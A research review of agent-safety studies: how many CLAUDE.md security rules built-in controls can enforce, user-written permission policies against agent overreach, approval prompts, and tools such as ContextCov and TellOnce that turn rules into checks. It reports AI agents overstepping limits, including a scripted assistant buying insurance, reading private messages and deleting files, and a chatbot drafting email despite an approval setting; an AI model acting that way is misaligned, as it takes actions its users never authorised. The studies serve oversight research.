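*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written security rules Claude Code could enforce without extra code. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files through GitHub's search in August 2026, split them into lines and sentences, and kept the 4,661 segments that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not". Claude Sonnet 5 classed 870 of these as security rules, meaning that ignoring them could harm security or privacy, and judged whether a built-in control matched each one.

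A control matched a rule only if it covered the same action and target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and the person who must approve it. Controls that would also block many safe actions did not count. Hooks did not count either, because they need code or a model's judgement.

| Who judged the match, and how | Rules with a matching control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all 870 rules | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
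| One person, loose reading | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Two people, strict reading | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

On the loose reading, a control matches a rule if it can target the command, file or web domain the rule concerns. On the strict reading, it must cover the whole rule. For "run npm publish only when cutting a release", a permission rule can block the command or require approval every time, but it can't detect whether a release is under way, so it matches only on the loose reading.

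Yan treats 4.4% as the main result, but the strict reading may be too narrow in practice. If the harness asked before every `npm publish`, the owner would know whether a release was due and could answer. Yan does accept an ask rule as a match for "commit and push only when asked", which relies on the user's knowledge in much the same way.

Two security practitioners checked 180 of the segments without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The sample contained 60 segments that the model had classed as unrelated to security, 60 security rules without a matching control and 60 with one. The practitioners agreed on whether a segment was a security rule 90% of the time. Both considered 115 of the segments to be security rules, and they agreed on whether a control matched for 111 of those. Yan points out that this shows people can apply the definition consistently, not that the definition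 draws the line in the right place.

The practitioners accepted only 35% of the model's matches, partly because its prompt had told it to count doubtful cases as matches. They also accepted 89.4% of its security rules and estimated that it had found 67.2% of all those among the segments. Together, these corrections produce the strict estimate:

matches: 144 × 0.35 ≈ 50.4

security rules: 870 × 0.894 ÷ 0.672 ≈ 1,157

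share with a match: 50.4 ÷ 1,157 ≈ 4.4%

The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Each of the 60 sampled segments that the model had classed as unrelated to security represents about 63 others. By the paper's figures, about six of the 60 were security rules after all, and none had a matching control. If one of them had been matched, the estimate would have risen to about 10%.

The search for rule words also missed many rules. One practitioner read 50 complete files and found 95 security rules, of which the search had captured 63 (66.3%). Most of the others were plain statements, were spread over headings and fragments, or used different words. The percentages therefore describe only rules that contain the search words, and nobody knows whether the missed rules have matching controls as often.

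The files came mainly from small, recent projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars. When Yan ran the language model on the CLAUDE.md files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had collected, it found matching controls for 25.1% of the security rules. The exact share depends on the files and the standard used, but in every version of the count, most rules have no matching control.

The wording of a rule doesn't show whether it has a matching control. By the model's count, a control matched 25% of the rules whose first rule word was "always", 23% for "never", 19% for "do not", 11% for "only" and 7% for "must", with wide and overlapping margins of error. "Do not run rails credentials" has a matching control because it names a command, while "Never commit secrets or tokens" is worded just as firmly but has none.

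### Sorting the shop's last three rules

| Rule | What a built-in control can do | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Never commit secrets | Keep the agent's file tools away from a known password file | Recognising a secret in a commit |
| 6. Never run `npm publish` | Block the command before it runs | Publishing by means the owner has not listed |
| 7. Ask before deleting customer data | Ask whenever the agent uses a particular deletion tool | Recognising customer data in a general command |

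Rule 6 is the easiest to enforce. The owner adds a deny rule for `npm publish` and another for `pnpm publish`. The sentence in CLAUDE.md is still useful because it can keep the agent from planning a release that the harness will block.

No built-in control enforces rule 5, because permission rules can recognise a commit command but don't check the commit's contents. Denying the agent access to a password file leaves it with fewer secrets to commit, but that is a different rule. To enforce rule 5, the owner has to add a tool, such as a program that scans each commit for passwords. The harness could also ask for approval before every commit, but the owner would then have to spot the secret.

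Whether the harness can enforce rule 7 depends on how the shop stores its data. If the agent can delete customer records only through a dedicated tool, an ask rule for that tool is enough. It works even for the request to "clear out the accounts nobody has used since 2023", because the harness asks for confirmation whether or not the model treats the request as permission. But if the agent works on the database with general commands, the harness can check only the text of a command, not whose records it will remove. Asking before every database command would cover rule 7 but would also interrupt many harmless requests.

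The model in Yan's study found matches for 31.5% of rules about destructive commands, but for only 6.9% of those about approval and 5.6% of those about personal data. These figures are rough, because the model and a practitioner put a rule in the same group only 57% of the time. Their disagreement is understandable, since Rule 7 could belong to any of the three groups.

### Does a written rule give false assurance?

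Yan argues that an instruction file can give its author false confidence. Programmers often learn of a mistake because the code won't compile or a test fails, but someone who adds "Never commit secrets" to CLAUDE.md gets no response. The rule looks like one the harness could enforce, and the author has to read the permission documentation to learn that it isn't. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" and expects the problem to be worst for people with little security experience, who are least likely to notice it.

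Users still lack feedback once the agent is at work, since a month without a reported leak may only mean that nobody noticed one. Yue's weeks of success with the test inbox were also weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a larger inbox.

CLAUDE.md doesn't show which rules are enforced, but Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists the permission rules. If the shop's owner knew to compare that list with CLAUDE.md, they could discover that rule 6 has an enforced counterpart and rule 5 doesn't.

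Yan's percentages do not show how many projects are unprotected, because a team may enforce a rule with a hook, a password scanner or a check on its shared repository, none of which Yan examined. Yan also did not look at whether projects had switched on the controls that matched their rules, so some "matched" rules may have had no enforcement. The language model classified about half of the 870 rules as ones that added code could check, but no person verified that figure.

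An agent can still follow a rule that no control enforces. In the compliance tests, agents followed many rules that existed only as written instructions. That level of compliance may be good enough for a naming convention, but few owners would accept it for customer data.

The biggest gap in the argument is that Yan studied files without measuring what their authors believed, so the study cannot show that anyone had false assurance. A developer may write "Never commit secrets" knowing that it is only a request. Most of the experienced programmers who tried ZORO, for example, doubted at first that an agent would follow their rules. People without that experience may be more trusting. A study could test this by showing authors their own rules, asking which violations the harness would block, and comparing the answers with their settings.

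Settings can also give users false assurance. Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026 with a permission set to "Needs approval". The chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the action was marked in the browser's technical log as not requiring approval. They concluded that a model sometimes reviews such actions in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off except by removing access to the tool. In Codex, a similar review was an explicit option, off by default.

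An unrequested draft does little harm, and the products may have changed since, but the user had chosen a setting that appeared to mean they would be asked first. The shop's owner could test an ask rule for rule 7 by telling the agent to delete an invented customer and seeing whether the harness asks for approval.

### Who can write an enforced rule

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products as of April 2026, 14 of which let people write rules. It records who is meant to write each product's rules and what makes the agent comply. It concludes that ordinary users write rules in plain language and depend on the model to follow them, while developers and administrators write settings or code that fixed checks enforce. The paper calls this a "structural usability cliff", because a user would have to become a developer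 to reach the reliable controls.

Their own classification is less bleak. It lists four places where end users write rules. Two of them, CLAUDE.md and Cursor rules, are advice, but fixed checks enforce the other two, Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission options in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. The researchers worked from documentation and similar sources and did not watch anyone try to set a rule, so the survey can't show how hard a shop owner would find it.

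Claude Code makes it very easy to create an enforced rule that gives the agent more freedom. When it asks for permission to run a command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and the harness saves an allow rule for future sessions. To block `npm publish` or make the agent ask before deleting something, the user has to open the permissions dialog or edit a settings file.

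## What people without software backgrounds decide when they set permissions in advance

Rule 7, "Ask before deleting customer data", expresses a preference. The shop's owner wants a say in deletions, but the rule doesn't settle whether any particular record may be deleted. Rule 6, which forbids `npm publish`, is a commitment because it settles future cases in advance.

What a task authorises can differ from what the owner would prefer. If the owner asks an agent to book a courier, the task authorises paying for the courier, even if the owner would like to be asked before any spending. An action that goes beyond what the task asked for is overreach, so insuring the parcel would be overreach even if the owner wouldn't mind.

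Permission rules ought to help against overreach by AI agents, since users set them calmly and in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on people who do not work in the software industry, the group most research on agents leaves out.

### One simulated day, three ways to decide

Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026 and analysed the results of 113. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, in which it sorted an inbox, got the user to the airport and wrapped up the trip plans. The user's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach:

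- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

The approval group (34 people) allowed or denied each action. In the model-review group (44 people), a language model had let eight actions run, blocked none, and left ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.

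Before the day began, the 35 people in the rules group set one standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each, they chose "Do it automatically" (allow), "Ask me first" (ask) or "Never". Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

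All three groups saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions. Yan fixed the model's decisions and the category of each action beforehand, so any misclassified action would affect all participants.

### More overreach got through under the rules

| | Approval group | Model-review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
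| Prompts per person, for all actions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the action and its place in the day, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from the approval group remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions ran in all three groups, so the approval group had not simply refused everything.

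The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce the total time, because writing them also took time. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, since users write the rules only once.

Permissive rules caused little of the overreach. The 35 people in the rules group each faced seven overreach actions, for a total of 245. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 back to the participant. Participants approved 133 of those 199, which made up about 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

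Whether this counts as a failure depends on the action. All 31 people in the rules group who saw the request to call the airport approved it, as did most people in the other groups. A user who approves such a call extends the agent's authority and may welcome the suggestion. But even excluding the airport call, approval rates were still 32% in the approval group, 40% in the model-review group and 61% in the rules group.

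Some approvals also contradicted participants' earlier judgments. Before the simulated day, every participant had judged two example actions in each category. Participants in the rules group later received 56 prompts to approve overreaching actions similar to an example they had said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have given in, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

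People in all three groups felt in control, and their ratings of control did not differ reliably between groups. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how much overreach a permission system stops.

### Why people chose "ask"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

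Participants' earlier answers suggest that they usually had a better reason for choosing "ask" than that it looked like the safe middle option. In 66 of the 140 cases, a participant had given different answers to the two examples in a category, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. In another 52, the participant had wanted to be asked about both examples, and 51 became "ask" rules. The other ten "ask" rules came from people who had given the same firm answer, "allow" or "never", to both examples. However, two examples are few, and the earlier questions offered the same three options, so the apparent safety of "ask" could have influenced those answers too.

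Choosing "never" for all four categories would have blocked every overreach action, but also six of the 11 required ones, including the ride to the airport. Private information was the only category where "never" would have blocked no required actions, because both of its actions were overreach. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", but they could not have known which actions would come up.

People seem more willing to decide in advance when the question is narrower. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people whether an assistant could share particular data with a particular tool for a given task. Participants chose "always share" in 33.8% of cases, ranging from 22.2% for finance to 55.6% for entertainment, and "never share" in 10.7%. They therefore settled about 45% of cases in advance, while participants in Yan's experiment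 settled only 19% of the rules. The comparison is rough, because participants in the data-sharing study believed they were training an assistant and Yan's were supervising one.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though with only 16 participants, all of whom already used agents. With an ordinary permission prompt, participants chose "always allow" in 13.3% of decisions. With a prompt that could limit the permission, for example to one folder or one recipient, they chose it in 46.3%. An action outside those limits triggered a new prompt, so participants could choose "always allow" without giving the agent access to everything the tool could reach.

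Products can also make permissions hard to revoke. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke a permission to delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it when reopened. Of the 21 proposed permission systems they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. Users who suspect that "allow" might be permanent therefore have good reason to choose "ask".

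Wang and colleagues argue that people express their intent more reliably through rules, approvals and limits than a model can infer it from a request. Yan's result qualifies this, because someone can write a rule without making their intent clear.

### Why they then approved so much

Participants in the rules group liked to choose "ask", which explains why so many decisions came back to them, but not why they approved more of them than the approval group did. Even if everyone in the rules group had chosen "ask" for everything, they would have received only the same seven overreach prompts as the approval group.

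Reduced vigilance from having fewer prompts doesn't explain the result, because the model-review group had slightly fewer prompts than the rules group and approved much less overreach. The mix of prompts doesn't explain it either. Overreach made up 39% of prompts in the approval group, 52% in the rules group and 70% in the model-review group, but the groups' approval rates don't follow that order.

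But the prompts may have meant different things to the groups. Yan told the model-review group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so participants could take each question as a sign of a possible problem. In the rules group, a question meant only that the participant had wanted to be asked. This could explain the gap between those two groups, but the approval group received no such sign and still approved the least.

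Another possibility is that writing rules makes people confident that they are protected, so they relax. The similar ratings of control count slightly against this, but confidence could affect behaviour without showing up in a questionnaire at the end. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because the only participants who worked under rules had also written them. Giving some participants the same rules ready-made would separate the effect of writing rules from the effect of working under them.

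Part of the difference in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. Participants who chose "never" for private information were not asked about it, so more permissive participants answered those prompts. But this selection cannot explain why a larger share of overreaching actions ran overall. Including actions that the rules decided without a prompt, 60.4% of overreaching actions ran in the rules group and 40.3% in the approval group.

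Yan also checked whether the rules group had started out with more permissive views. After adjusting for participants' earlier answers, the gap in approval rates between the rules and model-review groups was still about 20 points. The cause remains unknown, and the experiment supports conclusions only about each of the three designs as a whole.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The assistant's actions were scripted and no real money or data was at stake. Participants might have guarded their own bank records more carefully. A typical session took about 11 minutes, which gave them little time to tire of prompts and probably favoured the approval group.

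The way people entered the rules group is a more serious concern. Yan first assigned participants to the three groups at random. Of the 94 usable submissions among the first 100, only 16 came from the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 from the other two. Yan then assigned all later recruits to the rules group. These recruits did not create the result, since the gaps in overreach blocked were slightly larger in the original sample, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

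Only 16 people were in the group that wrote rules. An even split would have put about 31 in each group, and chance alone would rarely produce such a shortfall. If the assignment was meant to be even, more people may have dropped out when they had to write rules, and those who stayed may have been more agreeable.

Yan preregistered the main outcomes and exclusions, but the analyses of why overreach got through were exploratory. Yan is also the only author, so a replication by another team would be very useful.

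The experiment provides little evidence about the model review people use now, because its reviewer could only let an action run or pass it to the participant. Claude Code's automatic mode, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), can block an action and leave the agent to find another way.

### How people answer prompts elsewhere

Yan's approval group refused most overreach, but users of real products refuse very little. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company also gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and included one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts in each session. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of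 the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making that reviewer the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The contrast with Yan's participants still makes sense, because seven of the 18 prompts in the approval group involved overreach, while the testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones. Yan also described each action in plain language, whereas a coding agent usually shows the command itself.

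The same two problems appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

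Better prompts may help users reject unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Participants approved fewer of these unsafe requests with each step in the table.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
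| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% |

The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt and 16 with the shortest, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The study was exploratory, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, the shop's owner would do better with a prompt that repeats rule 7 and lists the accounts that would be deleted than with one that shows only a database command.

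People seem to want agents to stop and check with them. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than only at the end. In Salerno and colleagues' own survey of software practitioners, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission, but 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

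People can state stricter limits in a survey than they set as rules. In the same survey, 61.7% of the practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but only ten of Yan's 35 participants chose "never" for private information when they had to set a rule. The groups and questions differed, but a rule can also block something useful, which a survey answer can't.

Experienced users do set permissions in advance, but often permissive ones. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Repeated prompts may therefore lead people to grant permissions they would not have granted at the start.

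Yan proposes that the system notice repeated approvals and suggest a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Yan would have the user confirm the rule, but a tired user may approve that prompt too.

### Would free text do better than fixed choices?

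No published study seems to have compared free-text rules with fixed choices for the same people and actions. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried offered fixed choices, in the form of a list of permissions. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, had no permission settings for its browser. Six of the 21 research proposals accepted rules in plain language.

The main argument for free text is that it would let people make distinctions that Yan's categories did not allow. Someone who wants the assistant to pay for a requested ride but not for insurance could write "Pay for what I asked for, up to $40, and buy nothing else". That rule correctly settles all three spending actions in the simulated day without a prompt, which none of the fixed choices could do.

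The argument against it is that people leave gaps in their rules, as studies of earlier systems found, and a model may fill those gaps differently than the writer would. In the study by Li and colleagues, each of the 16 participants also wrote three limits in plain language, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is a US tax form). The system correctly turned 45 of the 48 limits into enforceable rules. The other three were too vague. For example, "don't touch my photos" leaves open whether the agent may look at them.

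All the limits they describe were firm, either banning something or stating the only thing allowed. This may be due to the task rather than the use of free text, because the task asked participants for a constraint and the system turned each one into a ban. People given a blank box without that prompt might well write "ask me first", as the shop's owner did in rule 7.

Even with fixed choices, something still has to decide which actions count as "deleting" or "spending". Yan built a separate system that used a language model for this. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Participants did not encounter these errors in the experiment, so the four standing rules could protect people less well in a real product.

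Free text and formal permissions can also be combined. In *AC4A* (2026), the user types a sentence, such as one that lets the agent look at July in their calendar, and the system turns it into a formal permission that the user can check and edit before it takes effect. This keeps the flexibility of free text, and users can catch some of the system's misreadings if they read the permission more carefully than people typically read approval prompts.

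A fair comparison of free text and fixed choices would have to vary the breadth of the rules separately from their format. Otherwise, better results with free text might only show that people do better with narrow rules, which a longer list of fixed choices could also provide.

The shop's owner can apply the distinction to rule 7 without waiting for that study. The rule could read, "Never delete a customer who has an unfinished order. For any other customer, list the accounts and ask." This settles the clearest cases in advance and leaves the owner fewer decisions to make when busy. In CLAUDE.md the rule would still be only advice, but the owner would have decided what to enforce.

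## Tools that help people write rules and check them

The owner's rewritten rule 7 begins "Never delete a customer who has an unfinished order". A program with access to the shop's orders and the agent's deletions could check whether the agent followed that rule. No program could check rule 3, "Write clean code", because programmers would disagree about which code is clean.

A rule is checkable if people given the evidence available to the tool would agree on whether the agent followed it. Checkability therefore depends on the tool as well as the rule's wording. For example, people can tell whether the agent followed rule 2 from a log of its commands, but not from the finished commit.

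Some clear rules cannot be checked. "Read the whole complaint before you answer it" is clear, but a log shows only that the agent opened the message. Other rules can be checked, but not in time to enforce them. For example, a tool may detect that the agent deleted a customer's record without asking, but by then the record is gone. Built-in controls act in time, but most written security rules have no matching control, so the tools described here add their own checks.

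Some rules are better left unchecked. Truong and colleagues wrote a check for every mandatory rule in their benchmark, but deliberately wrote none for 166 rules that said what contributors "should" do. A recommendation allows exceptions, so departing from it isn't clearly a breach.

### Five kinds of help

Tools can help at several points, from the first draft of a rule to the record of how the agent applied it.

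| Help | What the tool does | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting faults in the text | Flags rules that are duplicated, contradictory or out of place | Two lines name different test commands |
| Asking about gaps | Puts questions to the author | "Does the mailing list count as customer data?" |
| Trying the rule on examples | Shows how the agent behaves under the rule, or which cases would break it | A checkout fix that also renames functions elsewhere |
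| Turning the rule into a check | Produces a program, or instructions for a model, that decides whether the agent kept the rule | A program that stops `npm` commands |
| Reporting | Records when the rule applied and what happened | "Rule 2 applied to 14 commits and the agent kept it in 12" |

Spotting faults requires the least work from the author, because software can search the text without the author's help, as dos Santos and colleagues did for their six configuration smells. But some faults, such as the conflict between rules 3 and 4, aren't visible in the text.

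Asking users questions about their rules would help more with gaps, but there is little evidence on this. Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) suggested in *ConstitutionMaker* that a model could respond to a vague rule about asking follow-up questions with "What kind of follow up questions should be asked?", but left this for future work.

### Turning reactions into rules

People often know that they dislike an answer before they can say what rule would have prevented it. ConstitutionMaker, an early tool from Google Research, helps users write rules from their reactions to a chatbot's replies. The user describes the chatbot and talks to it, and the tool shows three candidate replies at each turn. The user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. For praise and criticism, a model suggests three reasons, and the user picks one or types another. The tool turns the reason into a rule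 and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. The user can then edit the rule and rewind the conversation to see whether the replies change.

One participant told a holiday chatbot about a week in Japan and immediately received a full itinerary. She complained that it ignored her interests. The tool added the missing trigger and action by turning her complaint into a rule to ask about the user's interests before offering an itinerary.

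Fourteen people at a large technology company used both the full tool and a version without the feedback features. They wrote an average of 6.78 rules per chatbot with the full tool and 4.42 without it, and 12 of the 14 preferred the full tool. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of turning feedback into rules at 5.86 for the full tool and 3.93 for the other version. The participants included designers, researchers and software engineers, so some may not have been programmers, but all had written prompts before.

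These results concern how writing the rules felt to users. Petridis and colleagues did not measure how often the chatbots followed the rules, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. Of the 95 rules people wrote with the full tool, 40 came from praise for something the chatbot had already done without being told. Some of those rules may have made the chatbot do it more consistently, since perhaps only one of the three replies had shown it, but others probably added nothing. For 37 of the 40, the user had picked a reason suggested by the model, so the rules may also reflect the model's preferences more than the user's.

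Rules based on a single reply could be too narrow. One participant praised the chatbot for asking about the budget, and under the resulting rule it asked only about the budget before recommending a destination. People who wrote their own rules tended to make them too vague. "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" was meant to make the chatbot ask about allergies before planning meals, but rules like this often had no effect.

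### Tools tried by therapists and lawyers

More recent studies have recruited experts in fields other than software. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) first watched nine mental health experts help OpenAI draft rules for a chatbot in 19 workshops over 15 weeks. The experts wanted to try out their ideas quickly on realistic conversations, so PolicyPad gives a group a shared document for drafting and each member a private panel for testing how a model behaves under the draft rules.

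Ten mental health experts and 12 legal experts used PolicyPad in eight groups. Compared with a baseline, it led to more policies that went beyond OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's published principles for Claude, for example on when the chatbot should defer to a human expert. This is evidence that the tool helps experts contribute something new, but not that a model follows the resulting rules more often.

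*Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured approach from IBM. For each risk, the person writing the rules lists what a chatbot's reply cannot contain and what it may contain. In an example about beer for under-age drinkers, the reply cannot suggest ways around an age check but may state the legal drinking age. Software can use these lists to generate test questions or check replies for violations.

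The team tried the format with two small groups. In the first, five specialists, including legal, security and AI experts, revised 102 draft policies, and a sixth person decided which to approve. The group ended with 80, partly because many drafts overlapped. In the second, three legal experts wrote a new policy. They understood the format easily but copied the file into Word to edit it and track changes. Finding overlaps took so long that the team built a tool to flag content that one policy allows and another forbids. Baracaldo and colleagues advise having experts check the conflicts it flags.

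Both groups mostly ignored the fields that specify the type of reply and the error to raise when a reply breaks the policy. The researchers suggest that software developers can fill these in later. But whether to refuse, change the subject or pass the customer to a person is as much a business decision as a technical one, and a shop owner may have no developer to ask.

Of the people studied, these experts are the most similar to users who don't program, though IBM's participants often worked on AI safety and regulation. The experts also wrote rules for what a chatbot tells the public, which is easier to inspect than what an agent does to files and accounts.

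### ContextCov turns a file into checks

Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, describes a system that reads a coding agent's instruction file and generates checks from it. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and records the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" should apply only to tests of the backend, the part of a program that users don't see.
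2. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense without the headings.
3. The model sorts the rules by what they govern, which may be commands, source code or architecture (how the parts of a program fit together).
4. A coding agent writes a program to check each rule, tries it on the project and revises it. For architectural rules that need judgement, it writes instructions for a model instead.
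5. The system runs the checks while the agent works and sends it an explanation of each violation.

ContextCov checks each kind of rule differently. For commands, it places a small program in front of the real one. If an agent in Microsoft's VS Code project tries to run `npm run compile`, which the project forbids, this program blocks it and shows the agent the rule and what to do instead. For source code, ContextCov searches the code's structure for forbidden patterns. For architecture, it maps which files depend on which others and looks for prohibited connections. When a model has to judge whether a rule was broken, ContextCov only issues a warning.

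ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm", it blocks the rival package managers npm, yarn and bun everywhere in the project. The rule's author might want that, unless an old folder still needs npm. Sharma argues that a wrongly blocked command shows the rule's author where to add an exception, whereas a missed violation stays hidden.

To test ContextCov, Sharma had a model write instruction files for 12 Python projects, based on each project's documentation and settings. ContextCov generated 788 checks from these files. The checks found 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code, and human reviewers judged 82.8% of a sample of 384 to be real. An agent then attempted 300 tasks with the instruction file alone, with a second model criticising its work, and with ContextCov.

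| | File alone | With a critic model | With ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final work without violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The compliance figures are biased in ContextCov's favour because its own checks did the scoring. The agent had up to five rounds to satisfy those checks, so the 88.3% mainly shows that an agent can pass checks when it can see which ones it failed. When the critic model judged the same final work, it found no violations in 30.1% of the results with ContextCov and 29.2% with the file alone. The critic may be a poor judge, but its verdicts don't independently support the improvement.

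The 50.3% figure is also doubtful, because the paper gives the same results for that group (151 clean results and an average of 1.01 violations) whether the checks or the critic did the judging. One set may be a copying error.

The gain in tasks solved was measured with the projects' own tests, so it doesn't have this problem. With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the file alone, and failed nine that it had solved with the file alone (p = 0.031). This difference would not be significant after correcting for the study's three comparisons.

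Nobody outside the project, programmer or not, seems to have used ContextCov in this evaluation. Sharma suggests that people who write rules inspect the generated checks to see how the system interpreted their rules. If the check for "Ensure a clean architecture" looks too narrow, the writer learns that the rule was too vague. This is a good idea for people who can read Python, the language of the checks, but it excludes those who can't, and they need the most help.

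### TellOnce turns a correction into a rule

TellOnce (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from what the user says when the agent gets something wrong, so it needs no instruction file. A model first checks whether the user's message contains a correction that might matter again. "Be detailed this time" applies only to the current task, whereas "from now on, be more detailed" changes a lasting rule. If the correction is lasting, the model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant and whether the rule applies everywhere or to one project. It then checks the existing rules so that it can revise an old one instead of adding a near-duplicate.

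Each rule then gets one of four outcomes. Nobody has run the shop's file through TellOnce, but the published criteria suggest which outcomes three of its rules would get.

| Outcome | When it applies | The shop's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | The rule is simple, applies everywhere and has no conditions | Rule 1 (pnpm), only if the owner restates it in a suitable form |
| Check by a model | Deciding needs interpretation, but the evidence is available | Rule 1 as written, and perhaps rule 4 (unrelated refactoring) |
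| Guidance only | The rule is clear, but no check proves reliable | Rule 4, if its checks fail |
| Inactive | The meaning remains unclear | Rule 3 (clean code) |

Rule 1 looks ideal for a programmed check, and ContextCov would create one. TellOnce's programmed checks are more limited. They can enforce a word limit, require certain fields in a structured reply or compare one value with another. Rule 1 concerns a single project and matters only when the agent installs packages, so TellOnce would probably have to use a model to check it.

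Before TellOnce activates a check, a model generates three to nine examples, some that keep the rule, some that break it and some to which it doesn't apply. For rule 4, a fix that changes only the checkout page keeps the rule, and one that also reorganises the contact page breaks it. If the owner has asked only for a summary of last week's sales, the rule doesn't apply. In a separate call, a model labels the examples without being shown the intended answers. Every label must match the intended answer, and the check must then give the right result on every example. If not, TellOnce can revise the check up to three times before giving up on it.

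The fix for the checkout page might also tidy a function that both pages use, and two careful programmers could disagree about whether that is unrelated refactoring. If the examples include this case, the labels may conflict and rule 4 could end up as guidance. Otherwise, the check may pass even though nobody has settled the question.

Rule 3 shows a risk in the fourth outcome. The agent never sees an inactive rule, and the published procedure has no step for asking the user to clarify it. Dropping "Write clean code" would do little harm, but an owner who wrote an unclear rule about customer data might assume it was in force.

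### How well TellOnce works

The most useful test compares the same learned rules with and without the checks. Zhou and colleagues asked three models to answer questions about a changing collection of work files and to make travel plans. Simulated users had corrected the agents on earlier tasks. The table shows the share of new requests on which an agent broke at least one of its user's preferences.

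| Test and model | No memory of corrections | Relevant rules as text | Rules and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work files, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| Work files, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Work files, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

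Most of the improvement came from giving the agent the rules as text, except for Haiku on the work files. Checking the rules added another 15 to 16 points on the work files and less than three on travel. The agents' task performance changed little.

The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote and reviewed the checks, applied them and scored the final results. If it misinterpreted a preference, it could have made the same mistake at every stage, and the score would not show it. The labelling test is also weaker because the same model writes and reviews each check, although the reviewer doesn't see the intended answers.

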